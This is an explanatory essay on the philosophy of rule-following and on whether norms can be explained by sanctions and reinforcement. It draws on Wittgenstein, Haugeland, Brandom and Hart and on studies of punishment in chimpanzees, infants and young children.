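# Following a rule and believing one is following it, when norms are explained by sanctions and reinforcement

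## What is the difference between following a rule and thinking one is following it?

A norm is a standard by which an action can be right or wrong. The rules of chess, spelling, the road and arithmetic are all norms. Philosophers who write about rule-following ask what makes such a standard apply to a person, and what it takes for the person to act on it. Most of the current discussion goes back to a series of remarks in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) by the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951).

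Some later philosophers have tried to explain norms in terms of what people reward and punish, and to explain reward and punishment in terms of reinforcement, in which a response to behaviour makes that behaviour more or less likely in similar situations. Their critics reply that, on such an account, people could never punish an action by mistake, because punishing it would make it wrong. To judge this objection, we have to distinguish between an action being correct and someone taking it to be correct, a difference that is easier to state than to explain.

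### The pupil who adds two

Wittgenstein's best-known case is a lesson in arithmetic (§185). A pupil has learned to write down the natural numbers and, by the usual tests, has mastered them. His teacher then trains him to write the series 0, n, 2n, 3n and so on at the order "+n", with exercises and tests up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue the "+2" series past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012.

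The teacher protests that the pupil was supposed to add two. The pupil thought this was how he was meant to do it, and as far as he can tell he went on in the same way as before. Going back over the old examples does not help, since they all lie below 1000, where he and the teacher agree. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil may naturally understand the order as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". Similarly, somebody might naturally respond to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist.

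The case has three elements. The pupil wrote 1004 after 1000, an act that a camera could have recorded. The correct number was 1002. The pupil took 1004 to be correct. Correctness is a normative status, meaning that an action is right or wrong according to the rule, regardless of what anyone thinks. Taking or treating an action as right or wrong is a normative attitude, and both the pupil and the teacher have one.

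The status of an answer can differ from someone's attitude toward it in either direction, since a correct answer can be treated as wrong and a wrong one as correct. Suppose the pupil means to write 1004 but his pen slips and he writes 1002. He will cross it out even though it is correct. Similarly, a tired teacher may mark 1002 wrong in somebody else's exercise book although it is correct.

All this assumes that 1002 is the right number. Wittgenstein asks what makes it right (§186). One answer is that the teacher meant the pupil to write 1002 after 1000. But she presumably wasn't thinking of that step when she gave the order, or of 1868 after 1866, or of any of the infinitely many others. She may reply that she meant him to write the next number but one after every number he wrote, and that all the steps follow from this. But she and the pupil disagree about exactly what follows from that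 sentence at a given step.

Wittgenstein accepts that the teacher knew at the time that 1002 should come next. He takes this to mean, roughly, that she would have answered "1002" if someone had asked her (§187). That is a fact about her disposition, her tendency to respond in a certain way if the occasion arises. The pupil was presumably disposed to answer "1004".

### Acting in accord with a rule and following it

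Up to 1000, the pupil's figures fit the rule "add 2" and the rule "add 2 up to 1000, then add 4" equally well. Acting in accord with a rule means only doing what it requires, for whatever cause or reason, so a single stretch of behaviour can accord with many rules at once, including rules the agent has never heard of. A person follows a rule when she does what it requires because it guides her, and philosophers disagree about what this guidance consists in.

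A piece of rusting iron accords with a rule without following it. According to Stout's *Being subject to the rule to do what the rules tell you to do*, the iron is sensitive to moisture in the air but merely subject to the rule that iron rusts in moist air. If physicists had adopted the opposite rule, the iron would still have rusted. A law-abiding driver is sensitive to the rule as well as to the road, so her driving changes when she learns that the speed limit has changed.

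Wittgenstein gives cases against the idea that the difference lies in a feeling of guidance or a formula in the mind. In one, a man runs one point of a pair of compasses along a given line, his "rule", while the other point draws a second line (§237). He keeps altering the opening of the compasses, apparently with great precision, and never takes his eyes off the original line. Onlookers find no regularity in what he does and cannot learn his way of doing it. He appears to be guided, yet Wittgenstein is inclined to say that the line is not a rule. In another case, someone exclaims "Now I know how to go on" with nothing in his mind except perhaps a feeling of relief, and then continues a series without using the formula (§179). In certain circumstances we would say that he did know how to go on. Those circumstances, which may include his schooling in algebra, matter more than what passed through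 his mind at that moment.

### Why thinking so does not make it so

The pupil thinks he is adding two, but he is not. Wittgenstein states the general point in §202: "to think one is obeying a rule is not to obey a rule." He concludes that nobody can obey a rule "privately", because thinking one was obeying it would then be the same as obeying it. His example in §258 shows what kind of privacy he means.

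Wittgenstein imagines a man who keeps a diary of a certain sensation by writing "S" in his calendar on every day that he has it. The man cannot define "S" in other words, and the sensation has no outward expression that anybody else could go by. He therefore gives "S" its meaning by concentrating on the sensation as he writes, which is supposed to ensure that he remembers the connection correctly in future. But when he writes "S" again the following week, his only basis for calling this use correct is that the sensation seems the same to him. He would like to say that "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", but Wittgenstein answers that in that case we cannot talk about "right" here.

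The diarist's problem is that nothing independent of his memory determines whether he remembers correctly. Someone who misremembers a train time can look at the timetable, but the diarist can only check one recollection against another. Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it printed was true (§265). Some commentators read the example as a worry about bad memory, but several people can misremember as easily as one, so that worry would apply equally to public words. Philosophers still argue about how much the example rules out. The theory of norms needs only the narrower point that if a person's own verdict settles whether he has met a standard, he cannot fall short of it, so it is not a standard.

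A norm has to allow for mistakes. An order such as "add 2" divides the possible continuations into those that obey it and those that do not. If every continuation obeyed it, the teacher would have nothing to correct and might as well have given no order. Norms differ in this respect from predictions, which astronomers revise when a planet strays from its calculated orbit. A teacher whose pupil strays from "add 2" corrects the pupil and keeps the rule. A pupil who never makes a mistake is still adding two, provided that some other answer would have been a mistake.

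### The regress of rules

If a rule settles which steps are right, the person who follows it must apply it properly. The natural thought that she needs a further rule to do so leads to a regress, because she would have to apply that rule properly too.

In Wittgenstein's version (§§198–201), the pupil is given the sign "+2". People can take a sign in more than one way, so something has to settle that 1002 accords with it and 1004 does not. An interpretation such as "write the next number but one" cannot settle this by itself, because it is another string of words that the pupil can also take in his own way. A second interpretation would have to fix the sense of the first, a third the sense of the second, and so on. Also, whatever number the pupil writes, one interpretation makes it accord with the order and another makes it conflict, so neither "accord" nor "conflict" means anything.

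Wittgenstein calls this "our paradox", and Saul Kripke later made it the centre of an influential and much disputed reading of him. In the same remark, Wittgenstein traces the paradox to the mistaken assumption that grasping a rule always means interpreting it. One can also grasp a rule without interpreting it, and this shows in what people call "obeying the rule" and "going against it" in actual cases (§201). Justifications eventually run out, and then one just acts (§217).

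In *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars described another regress, about how anyone learns to speak. If learning a language means learning to obey the rules for its expressions, the learner must understand those rules before she can obey them. But a rule is a sentence, and a rule for using a word belongs to a language in which one can talk about that word. To learn her first language, she must therefore already know another that contains its rules, and to learn that one she must know a third, so no child could begin. Wittgenstein's regress concerns what makes a step right, while Sellars's concerns how anyone becomes able to take one. Both show that people must be able to do what a norm requires, and not just by luck, before they can consult any statement of it.

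The logic is easiest to see in the form that McCullagh (2002) gives it in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Practices*. Someone asks for the sum of 367 and 25, and gets the correct answer, 392. McCullagh takes two premises:

1. What makes the answer correct is that it is an application of the rule for the words in question.
2. Wherever a person can apply a rule correctly, she can also apply it incorrectly, for instance by answering 382.

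Given premise 2, 382 is also an application of the rule, though an incorrect one. So 392 must be correct because it is a *correct* application, not merely because it is an application. Under premise 1, a further rule for applying the original one must explain why the application is correct. But a person can misapply that further rule too, so it must also be applied correctly, which requires yet another rule.

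Robert Brandom, whose *Making It Explicit* (1994) is the main text in the debate about norms and sanctions, keeps premise 2 and rejects premise 1. On his view, the norms that people state as rules presuppose norms implicit in practice, which people can follow or violate without having put them into words. English speakers, for example, made and corrected grammatical mistakes long before anyone wrote an English grammar. Pettit, in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, starts from much the same point. When people judge that something is a game, or is crimson, they presumably follow rules, and to avoid a regress they must follow some of these basic rules without a definition to guide them.

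The step from the regress to practices is open to doubt, though, because McCullagh constructs a parallel regress for practices. A visitor to a church can take part in the custom of crossing oneself on entering and do it wrongly, so taking part is not enough to make her gesture correct; she must take part correctly. If a second practice, assessing how people cross themselves, settles whether she did, then people can take part wrongly in that practice too. Appealing to a practice therefore does not by itself stop the regress. McCullagh would rather reject premise 2. People disagree about how to apply many rules, but he thinks this is poor evidence that they could go wrong wherever they can go right, since they hardly ever disagree over simple arithmetic. He adds that in §202 Wittgenstein describes obeying a rule as *being* a practice, not as resting on one.

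He may well be right about the text. But errors can come to light without a dispute, since people often make mistakes in simple sums and agree afterwards that they did. And even if premise 2 is too strong, the weaker demand that a rule must exclude something still stands.

Wittgenstein saw that an appeal to practice needs further explanation. He asks how a signpost is connected with what a walker does, and suggests that other people may have trained her to react to it in a particular way. His imagined critic objects that this gives only a cause, which explains how she came to go by the sign but not what going by it consists in. Wittgenstein replies that he has mentioned more than a cause, since a person goes by a signpost only where there is a regular use of signposts, a custom (§198). He later asks which of two people is right if they react differently to the same order and the same training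 (§206). The training may explain both reactions, but that does not yet show which is right.

### Kant's contrast, and two kinds of believing

The idea that people have a special relation to rules is older than this debate. Kant wrote in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* that everything in nature works according to laws, but that only rational beings can act "according to the conception of laws", that is, according to principles. A falling stone conforms to the law of gravity without having any conception of it, whereas someone who repays a loan because she thinks debtors ought to repay is acting on a conception of a rule. Kant was writing about the will, not arithmetic, but his contrast is close to the one between acting in accord with a rule and following it.

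The word "ought" is useful only to someone who can make mistakes. If reason infallibly determined the will, a person would choose only what reason recognises as good. In the text that Lumen Learning publishes as *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant contrasts such a will with wills that are also subject to particular impulses, which do not always coincide with what reason requires.

Brandom reads the "conception" as the agent's own attitude of acknowledging a rule. On this reading, she acts on her understanding of the rule, which may be wrong, whereas the law of gravity moves the stone directly. Stout objects that placing this attitude between the rule and the action separates the two. The agent would respond to the rule in forming the attitude, but the action would then be a mere causal effect of the attitude. He prefers to describe the agent as subject to a second-order rule to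 do whatever the other rules require. The objection has some force against a crude two-stage picture of action. Brandom's reading has nevertheless set the terms for the debate about sanctions, because it holds that norms affect what people do through their attitudes.

"Attitude" and "believing that one is following a rule" can each mean two things here. One is an explicit belief, like that of the pupil, who defends it in words when the teacher challenges him. The other is taking something to be right or wrong in practice, without judging anything. For example, a small child who lacks the word "correct" may rub out a figure and start again. Wittgenstein describes a kind of teaching in which he influences the learner by expressing agreement, rejection, expectation and encouragement, and lets him go his way or holds him back (§208).

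The regress is a reason to think practical attitudes are more basic than explicit judgements. Judging that a step is correct means applying the concept *correct*, which a person can do rightly or wrongly. Explaining all norms by explicit judgements would therefore require a norm for those judgements, further judgements to explain that norm, and so on. For this reason, the dispute over sanctions is mostly about practical attitudes. A teacher who scowls when a pupil writes 1004 is treating it as wrong, whether or not she has any opinion about rules. On the reinforcement account, her scowl counts as treating it as wrong because it makes the pupil less likely to write 1004 the next time.

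## How can reward and punishment explain what it is to treat an action as wrong?

Wittgenstein's teacher can say what she finds wrong with 1004. But an explanation of norms that doesn't rely on them has to begin with creatures that cannot speak, and show how some of what they do to each other amounts to treating an action as wrong. The American philosopher John Haugeland imagines such creatures in *Heidegger on Being a Person* (1982). The paper freely interprets Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927), but its opening story doesn't depend on that interpretation, and Brandom takes up the idea early in *Making It Explicit*.

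### Haugeland's conformists

Haugeland's creatures live together and are conformists by nature. They copy one another, and they are censorious, meaning they tend to make their neighbours do the same and to suppress variation. For this they must be able to tell some situations and actions apart and to change each other's dispositions more or less permanently, but they do not need thought, reasoning or language.

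Under this pressure the creatures come to act alike in similar circumstances. Haugeland compares them to range animals that like company. Such animals form distinct herds, though chance and other factors determine how many herds there are and where. He thinks the dispositions of conformists likewise gather into clusters with clear gaps between them, and these clusters are the norms. Like a herd, a norm can outlast the creatures that maintain it, because the young grow into it as the old die.

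Haugeland calls a cluster of similar dispositions a norm, rather than just a common habit, when censure creates and maintains it. This gives the standard a "de facto normative force". He distinguishes norms from conventions as the philosopher David Lewis described them in 1969. A Lewis convention persists because each person has a reason to do what the others already do. Conformists need no such reason, and their norms may benefit nobody.

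Even chess could exist as an unwritten body of habits and corrections. To enforce it, players and teachers would have to treat the king differently from the other pieces, and a move differently from an accidental nudge, so their habits of censure would sort pieces and movements into kinds. Haugeland takes the same view of tools. Someone who carves graffiti with a screwdriver misuses it, however well he carves. An ape that reaches for bananas with a stick may succeed or fail, but Haugeland holds that it cannot misuse the stick, because apes have no practice that gives the stick a proper use.

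Haugeland uses an example about beehives to explain who is accountable for a breach. Suppose the members of a community are hives, each bee is only an organ of its hive, and one bee visits a forbidden flower. Suppose also that stinging any one bee tends to suppress whatever the bees in her hive have recently and conspicuously been doing. The other hives can then protect the flower by stinging the sisters of any bee that strays, much as parents spank a child's bottom for what the child stole with its fingers. The hive is accountable, rather than the bee, because the hive as a whole changes its behavior. The offender here is whatever learns from the punishment, so Haugeland's account depends heavily on the later effects of censure.

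The creatures can also censure themselves. Each normal disposition to do something in certain circumstances is paired with a separate disposition to censure failures to do it, so a creature can fail and then censure its own failure. A child does something like this when she rubs out her own figure before she has the word "correct".

### The hut and the leaf

Brandom sets out the logical structure of this kind of explanation, partly to find out where it fails. His own theory departs from it, but he treats it as a serious proposal. He calls it a "retributive approach to the normative", as Maroldi (2015) notes in *Making Normativity Explicit*, tracing the idea to the legal thought of the Enlightenment.

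On this account, an action is wrong in a community because its members treat it as wrong, and they treat it as wrong by being disposed to punish it. A response to an action is a punishment if it makes that action less likely in similar situations. Similarly, members treat an action as correct by being disposed to reward it, and a reward makes the action more likely. If all these steps hold, we can explain right and wrong entirely in terms of what creatures tend to do and how this changes what others tend to do.

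The last step needs a definition. Take an action A, a type of situation C, and a response R that follows when a creature does A in C. Let *p* be the probability that the creature does A the next time it is in C, given that R followed. Let *q* be what that probability would have been without R. R reinforces A positively if *p* is greater than *q*, and negatively if *p* is less than *q*. (Psychologists usually reserve "negative reinforcement" for something else, namely making a behaviour more likely by taking away something unpleasant. Brandom's usage is simpler.)

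In Brandom's example, members of a tribe may enter a certain hut only if they show a leaf from a certain kind of tree. Nobody has stated this rule, and perhaps nobody in the tribe could. But if someone goes in without the leaf, the others beat him with sticks.

Some invented numbers illustrate what the beatings have to achieve. Suppose that, before anyone minds, members of the tribe come to the hut without a leaf on 100 occasions and go in on 60 of them. Once the beatings begin, they go in on 15 of the next 100 occasions. In a neighbouring tribe with a similar hut, nobody ever reacts, and the figure falls from 60 to 55 as the novelty wears off. We would therefore have expected about 55 entries without the beatings, so *q* is roughly 0.55 and *p* roughly 0.15. The beatings lowered the probability by 40 percentage points, though a before-and-after comparison would suggest 45. If the figure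 had risen to 70 instead, the beatings would have been positive reinforcement, even if they were very painful.

The account has real attractions. It stops the regress of rules, because a man who swings his stick at people without leaves must be able to tell them from people with leaves, but he need not consult any statement of the difference. McCullagh's parallel regress for practices might seem to threaten here, since assessors can presumably go wrong too. The reinforcement account blocks this at the first step. The beating either makes leafless entry less likely or does not, and nobody has to judge the beating for it to have this effect. (Whether anyone could then beat a person by mistake is the question on which critics have concentrated.)

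The account also allows people to be wrong about whether they are following the rule. Suppose a woman picks her leaf at dusk from the wrong tree and walks in, sure that she is entitled to. The others beat her anyway. Their response does not depend on what she thinks, whereas Wittgenstein's diarist had only his own impression to go by. And because the account refers to dispositions, a man who slips in unseen has also done wrong, since the others would have beaten him if they had noticed.

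Norms also differ from mere regularities. If everyone in the tribe naps at noon and nobody minds the exceptions, napping is a habit. But if most people shelter in the hut without a leaf during a wet season and get a beating for it, the rule survives even though the majority break it. On this point the sanction account improves on Haugeland's, which allows norms only where behaviour actually clusters. The sanction account also explains why rusting iron isn't following a norm, since nothing responds to the rusting as right or wrong.

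The account is meant to avoid two views that Brandom, as Maroldi reports, calls "regulism" and "regularism". Regulism makes every norm depend on an explicit rule and so leads to the regress, while regularism reduces norms to regularities in behaviour. In *Implicit Norms*, Salis (2019) takes Wittgenstein's remarks to require any theory of norms in practice to avoid both. Anandi Hattiangadi argues in *Making It Implicit* that even Brandom's more elaborate theory fails to do this, and Salis replies that a correct understanding of sanctions can meet her objection.

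Finally, the reinforcement account uses only natural facts. A camera could have recorded that the pupil wrote 1004. If the account is right, enough cameras running for long enough could also have supplied good evidence that writing 1004 was wrong.

### Why reinforcement, and not harm or pain?

"Punishment" ordinarily suggests something bad for the person who receives it, so defining it by a change in probability may seem odd. At least three other definitions are more familiar.

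One problem with defining punishment as a response that harms is that responses can harm or discourage, and often do one without the other. A child who gets sweets for tidying her room will probably tidy it more often, even if the sweets ruin her teeth, and it would be absurd to say that her parents are punishing tidiness. Another problem is that harm depends on what is good for a creature, which itself seems to need a standard.

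The example of the sweets suggests defining a punishment as something the recipient wants to avoid. This is closer to ordinary usage, but it assumes that the recipient has wants. Brandom hopes to explain what beliefs and desires are about by appeal to norms, so he cannot explain the most basic norms by appeal to desires. A less ambitious theorist, who only wants to know what makes entering without a leaf wrong, could take desires as given and might do better with this definition.

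Defining punishment as pain avoids appealing to wants with definite objects, but the definition is too narrow. Fines, cold looks and exclusion can all be punishments without hurting the way a beating does. Some people, such as long-distance runners, also seek out pain without punishing themselves.

An account based on reinforcement requires no account of welfare, desire or feeling, and it applies to bees as easily as to people. But it is too broad. If a man breaks his leg on the step of the hut and cannot come back, he is less likely to enter it, yet the step has not treated his entry as wrong. The requirement that somebody respond to the action excludes the step, but not a neighbour who breaks the man's leg in a quarrel over his entry, which keeps him away without teaching him anything. A defender should probably add that the response must work by changing what the person is disposed to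 do while he is still able to do it.

### Punishing an action and thinking it wrong

Even if people make actions wrong by treating them as wrong, it does not follow that to treat an action as wrong is to negatively reinforce it. Ordinary life offers many apparent counterexamples.

A person can discourage an action without judging it wrong. A father with a headache snaps at his daughter for singing, and she sings less afterwards, but he does not think she did anything wrong and later apologises. A grocer who raises the price of pears makes his customers less likely to buy them, though he wants them to buy more. People also have reasons to punish that do not depend on a judgement of wrongness. *Punishment* explains that a victim who punishes may benefit because the offender behaves differently afterwards, or because an onlooker becomes less likely to cheat her. Bystanders who punish may gain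 a useful reputation.

Animals are harder cases for the reinforcement account. Brown-headed cowbirds lay their eggs in other birds' nests and, according to *Human and nonhuman norms*, destroy the whole nest to punish hosts that reject the eggs. If hosts learn from this to keep the eggs, the account implies that cowbirds treat it as wrong for a bird to refuse to raise another bird's chick. A defender can accept this, replying that the attitudes in question are practical and that no one claims cowbirds have a view about the duties of hosts. But this reply makes the notion of treating something as wrong very thin. The cowbird seems to do no more than make an unwelcome action less frequent, and we often do that with actions we think perfectly proper.

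People also judge actions wrong without punishing them. A dinner guest who hears his host mispronounce a name will usually say nothing. The natural reply is that the guest is disposed to correct the mistake but stays silent out of politeness, and would speak up among friends. This reply works for many cases, but less well for someone forgiving by temperament, who notices every mistake and would not correct any of them in any company. Anyone who gives this reply must also say which circumstances reveal the true disposition. They cannot choose the ones in which the guest does what he thinks the mistake deserves, because that would assume the judgement they are trying to explain.

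The strongest objection to the definition comes from punishments that don't discourage the behaviour they punish. A pupil who craves attention may interrupt more often the more his teacher scolds him. By the definition, her scolding is then positive reinforcement, and she is treating his interruptions as correct. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* reports a similar problem case from economic games in which players can pay to reduce the earnings of somebody who behaved badly. Adults do this even when they believe that the offender will never know about it. Such a player is plainly treating the behaviour as wrong, although she cannot be trying to discourage the offender and her response will not change what the offender does.

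The best repair is to classify responses by kind. Scolding usually discourages people, and so does taking their money when they notice, so a particular scolding or a secret deduction can count as a negative response because of its kind, even if it fails to discourage. I think this handles most of the examples in which punishment fails, without mentioning norms. But it makes the account less simple. Whether the teacher treats the interruption as wrong now depends on what scolding does to pupils in general, not on what her scolding does to this pupil, and one can group pupils and scoldings in more than one way. The repair also doesn't help with the father or the grocer, whose responses belong to kinds that do discourage.

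So practical attitudes are not identical to dispositions to reward and punish. They may still have grown out of such dispositions, or consist of them when certain further conditions hold. One plausible condition is that the punisher responds to the action no matter who suffers from it, as Haugeland's censorious neighbours do. This condition is easy to state in natural terms, and psychologists have looked for behaviour that meets it.

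### Chimpanzees and thieves

Third-party punishment is punishment by a bystander whom the offence did not affect. Riedl, Jensen and colleagues (2012), in *No third-party punishment in chimpanzees*, tested for it in captive chimpanzees. The study used 13 animals, according to the Los Angeles Times report *Crime, punishment and chimpanzees* (2012). When one chimpanzee stole food from another, the victim or a bystander could open a trapdoor that collapsed the food tray and put the food out of the thief's reach. Chimpanzees did this when their own food was stolen. They did not do it for other victims, even close relatives, as National Geographic reported in *Unlike humans, chimpanzees only punish when they've been personally wronged*. Riedl and colleagues suggest that third-party punishment as a means of enforcing cooperation may have arisen only in the human lineage.

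More than frustration drove the victims' response. In earlier experiments, reported in *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful*, Jensen, Call and Tomasello found that chimpanzees retaliated against another chimpanzee that had stolen from them, but did not knock away another's food merely because they had come off worse. Their response depends on what the other chimpanzee did, which is part of what we would expect of an attitude towards an action.

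These results pose a problem for the reinforcement account. If every victim punishes thefts from itself, every theft in the group is punished, and theft of any kind becomes less likely. The effect on thieves is the same as in a group with a norm against theft, even though each member objects only to losing its own food. To distinguish the two groups, a defender of the account has to include bystanders' reactions in the definition, and then concede that chimpanzees, although they discourage thieves, probably don't treat theft as wrong.

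The evidence supports only "probably", because it comes from a small group of captive animals that failed to punish in a single kind of apparatus. Outside such tests, chimpanzees sometimes intervene in others' quarrels. *Human and nonhuman norms* mentions reports of "policing", and *Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees* (2012) found it in several groups. High-ranking animals did the policing, which was rare but more frequent when the group was unstable. But *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* points out that breaking up a fight is not the same as punishing whoever started it. It adds that, in the largest observational study to report altruistic third-party punishment, outsiders intervened in only 14 of 175 observations.

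Human beings seem to punish antisocial behaviour towards others before they can talk. Kanakogi, Miyazaki and colleagues (2022), in *Third-party punishment by preverbal infants*, showed eight-month-olds figures on a screen. When an infant looked steadily at a figure, a stone fell and crushed it. Over five experiments with 120 infants, the researchers found that the infants used their gaze to punish figures that had behaved antisocially towards others. Even if this interpretation is right, the infants may simply have disliked the figures, without taking them to have broken a rule.

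### Children who correct a puppet

An experiment can separate disliking an action from treating it as a mistake by showing children the same action twice, once where it breaks a rule and once where it does not. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, did this with 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds. One of their games, "daxing", used a block, a Styrofoam board with a gutter at one end, and a bat made of pieces of wood. An adult pushed the block into the gutter with the bat and called this daxing. She also tilted the board so that the block slid in, and marked this as an accidental mistake. After the child had had a turn, a puppet named Max arrived, announced that he was going to dax, and tilted the board. In the control condition, the adult had presented both actions simply as things one could do, and Max said only that he was going to show the child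 something before he tilted the board.

The researchers counted a protest as normative if the child used normative words, as in "It does not go like this!", and as imperative if the child told Max what to do, as in "Take the stick!". The three-year-olds made significantly more normative protests when tilting was a mistake than when it was not (*t*(23) = 3.32, *p* < .01). The two-year-olds showed no reliable difference on this measure (*p* = .26). When the researchers counted imperative protests as well, the difference appeared across both ages.

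The children in the first study's control condition had never learned a rule, so the next study taught the game to all of another 24 three-year-olds. In this game, blocks went into holes in a wall according to the throw of a die. Max then used the blocks for ordinary building, after announcing either that he would dax too or that he would not dax and would rather build. The children protested far more when he had said he would dax (*t*(23) = 4.73 for normative protests, 7.40 when imperative ones were included). *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games* (Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues, 2009) reports a further experiment in which the same act was a mistake at one location and fine at the other. Three-year-olds were also sensitive to this difference.

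A dislike of building, or of tilting boards, would not produce this pattern. The children also had nothing to lose, and their protests were of the kind that usually gets people to stop. But the protests did not stop Max, who in the first two studies performed his action twice in every test, even if a child protested after the first attempt. If treating an action as wrong meant making that particular offender less likely to repeat it, these children would not have treated anything as wrong. Their protests count as treating his action as wrong only if we define the attitude by the effect that protesting usually has.

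The same data show attitudes that may not have led to any sanction. Before the main tasks, Max made simple practical mistakes that the children could help with, such as forgetting a tool he needed. Children who intervened more often at this stage also protested more often later (a correlation of .46, and .32 after allowing for age). Rakoczy and colleagues infer that some of the quiet children may have noticed Max's mistakes in the game but been too shy to object. If so, these children, aged two or three, were in the same position as the dinner guest.

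Critics have questioned whether the protests show an understanding of norms at all. In *Young children's protest*, Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) offer three other explanations for the original results. A child may object because Max disobeys the adult, because she thinks he cannot manage the game and wants to help him, or because of a mismatch between what he announced and what he then did. In the first case she still treats something as wrong, although it is not the breach of the game's rule. In the other two she need not be treating anything as wrong. Brandl and colleagues accept that the experiment with two locations avoids the mismatch, and they list none of the three problems for a 2011 study by Rossano and colleagues in which children protested against violations of property rights. This makes it harder to explain away all such protests. *Developing an understanding of social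 norms and games* argues that the rules which define a game are not social norms, and that experiments with games therefore give limited evidence about how children come to understand social norms. This objection matters less here, because the rules of games are norms in the sense that concerns the philosophers.

In later experiments, Schmidt and colleagues (2011) introduced new actions without any normative language, and the children still protested when the puppet did something else. According to Brandl and colleagues' summary, the children relied mainly on how intentionally the adult had acted. Grueneisen (2019) cites a 2016 paper by Schmidt, Butler and colleagues as part of the evidence that preschool children readily infer arbitrary rules from watching adults. Haugeland's conformists would behave the same way, since they copy what others do and then censure anyone who does it differently.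 These findings fit less well with the idea that a norm has to begin with punishment, because the children object to deviations they have never seen anyone punish.

In another follow-up, Schmidt and colleagues (2013) had children watch one person protest against another who was entitled to have an object or to play a game in a certain way. Three-year-olds treated the *protest* as out of place and defended the actor with remarks such as "Yes, you may play with it".

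All these results concern attitudes. The researchers decided what counted as daxing correctly before they tested any children, so they could say which of Max's actions were mistakes. Brandl and colleagues point out that some children also protested in the control conditions, sometimes in normative words, although Max had broken no rule there. Nobody took these protests to create a rule against what he did. The researchers could compare them with the more frequent protests in the experimental conditions only because their standard for Max's actions did not depend on what the children objected to.

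## If being wrong is being punished, can a punishment be mistaken?

The researchers who tested children with the puppet fixed the rules of the game in advance, but nobody has done this for Brandom's tribe. If the reinforcement account is right, the beatings themselves determine which entries into the hut are wrong, so it is hard to see how a beating could be a mistake.

Suppose 100 people enter the hut, 80 with a leaf from the right kind of tree and 20 without one. The guards at the door beat all 20, and in the poor light they also beat five people whose leaves are good. Most of us would say that 20 people entered wrongly and that the guards made five mistakes. On the simplest form of the reinforcement account, 25 people entered wrongly and the guards made no mistakes.

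| | Ordinary description | Reinforcement account |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entries | 20 | 25 |
| Correct entries | 80 | 75 |
| Mistaken beatings | 5 | 0 |

The effects of the beatings do not distinguish the five people from the 20. We can suppose that all 25 become less likely to repeat what they did, so that *p* is lower than *q* in every case. The five may stop bringing that kind of leaf. If so, the guards have taught them something. We would call it the wrong lesson, but the account gives us no grounds for doing so.

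### The collapse argument

The objection has five steps:

1. To treat an action as wrong is to punish it.
2. For an action to be wrong is for the people who enforce the norm to treat it as wrong.
3. So those people can never treat an action as wrong when it is not.
4. But they can, as the guards did five times.
5. So premise 1 or premise 2 is false.

This is the collapse argument. On the reinforcement account, the difference between being wrong and being treated as wrong collapses.

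The argument is valid, but premise 1 matters less than it seems to, because step 3 follows from premise 2 alone. If enforcers make an action wrong simply by treating it as wrong, it doesn't matter whether they do so by beating, scowling or silent disapproval. Giving up premise 1, perhaps because of the grocer or the dinner guest, therefore doesn't help a defender. Anyone who accepts that the guards made mistakes has to drop premise 2. Premise 1 adds a plain example of the problem, since it implies that nobody who enforces a norm ever punishes an innocent person.

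The collapse argument is about misjudged punishments, which punish actions that were not wrong. Step 3 is easily confused with a claim about punishments that are wrong because of how they are carried out. A guard who beats a man half to death for entering without a leaf punishes a wrong action, but still acts wrongly himself. The reinforcement account has some room for wrongful punishments of this kind, because a beating is also an action and other people can punish it.

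On the reinforcement account, the woman who picked her leaf from the wrong tree at dusk still entered wrongly, however sure she was. The account therefore separates correctness from the attitude of the person who acts, but not from that of the person who punishes, so it leaves no room for the punisher to be mistaken.

But if nothing makes the woman's entry wrong except what the guards do about it, her confidence can only have been a bad prediction of what they would do. The five people with good leaves made the same bad prediction, so on this account they were mistaken in exactly the way she was.

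A defender could deny premise 4 and say that the five did enter wrongly. Some practices do work like this. If a hostess decides where people sit as they arrive, a guest whom she moves to another chair cannot complain that she has misread the seating plan. But the guards are supposed to use the leaf rule to decide whom to beat, just as everyone else uses it to decide what to carry. If premise 4 is false, the guards cannot use it that way. People who enter can be wrong by the guards' standard, but the guards have only their own responses to go by, so whatever seems right to them is right, as it is for Wittgenstein's diarist.

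A defender might say instead that only the whole tribe's response counts. Individual guards could then be mistaken, but we could still ask whether the whole tribe can be.

### Deserving a punishment and receiving one

In the first chapter of *Making It Explicit* (pages 36 and 41), Brandom concludes from such cases that an act is wrong when it deserves punishment, whether or not anyone punishes it. Twenty people at the festival deserved the beating they got, and five were beaten without deserving it. Someone who slipped in without a leaf while the guards were looking away would have deserved a beating but escaped it.

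*The Concept of Law* (1961), by the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, contains an earlier criticism of the same kind. In the chapter *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, Hart discusses theorists, including the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, who define having an obligation as being likely to suffer if one disobeys. He begins with a gunman who orders his victim to hand over money. We would say that the victim was obliged to pay, meaning roughly that he paid to avoid something worse, but not that he had an obligation to pay. Conversely, a swindler who leaves without paying his rent had an obligation to pay it, even if he felt no pressure to pay and had nothing to fear.

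One of Hart's two objections to the definition is that it turns ordinary statements into contradictions. We can say that a man had an obligation to report for military service but that there was no chance anyone would make him suffer for staying away, because he had left the country or bribed the police. This would be incoherent if having an obligation meant being likely to suffer.

The objection Hart calls fundamental is that where people have a rule, a breach gives them a reason or justification for a hostile reaction, as well as a basis for predicting one. He compares someone who denies this to an observer who has watched a traffic signal for a while and knows that cars will probably stop when it turns red. The observer may predict very well, but he has missed that the drivers take the red light as a reason to stop.

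This second objection applies directly to the reinforcement account. Suppose someone asks a guard why he beat the woman who had the wrong leaf, and he answers that she had no right to go in. If having no right to go in just means being beaten by the guards, he has said only that he beat her because he beat her. In a later chapter, *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart points out that a prediction theory cannot apply to a court's own statements of the law. A judge who wonders what the law requires is not trying to predict her own decision. Similarly, a guard who holds a leaf up to the light is trying to learn something about the leaf, not to predict what he will do.

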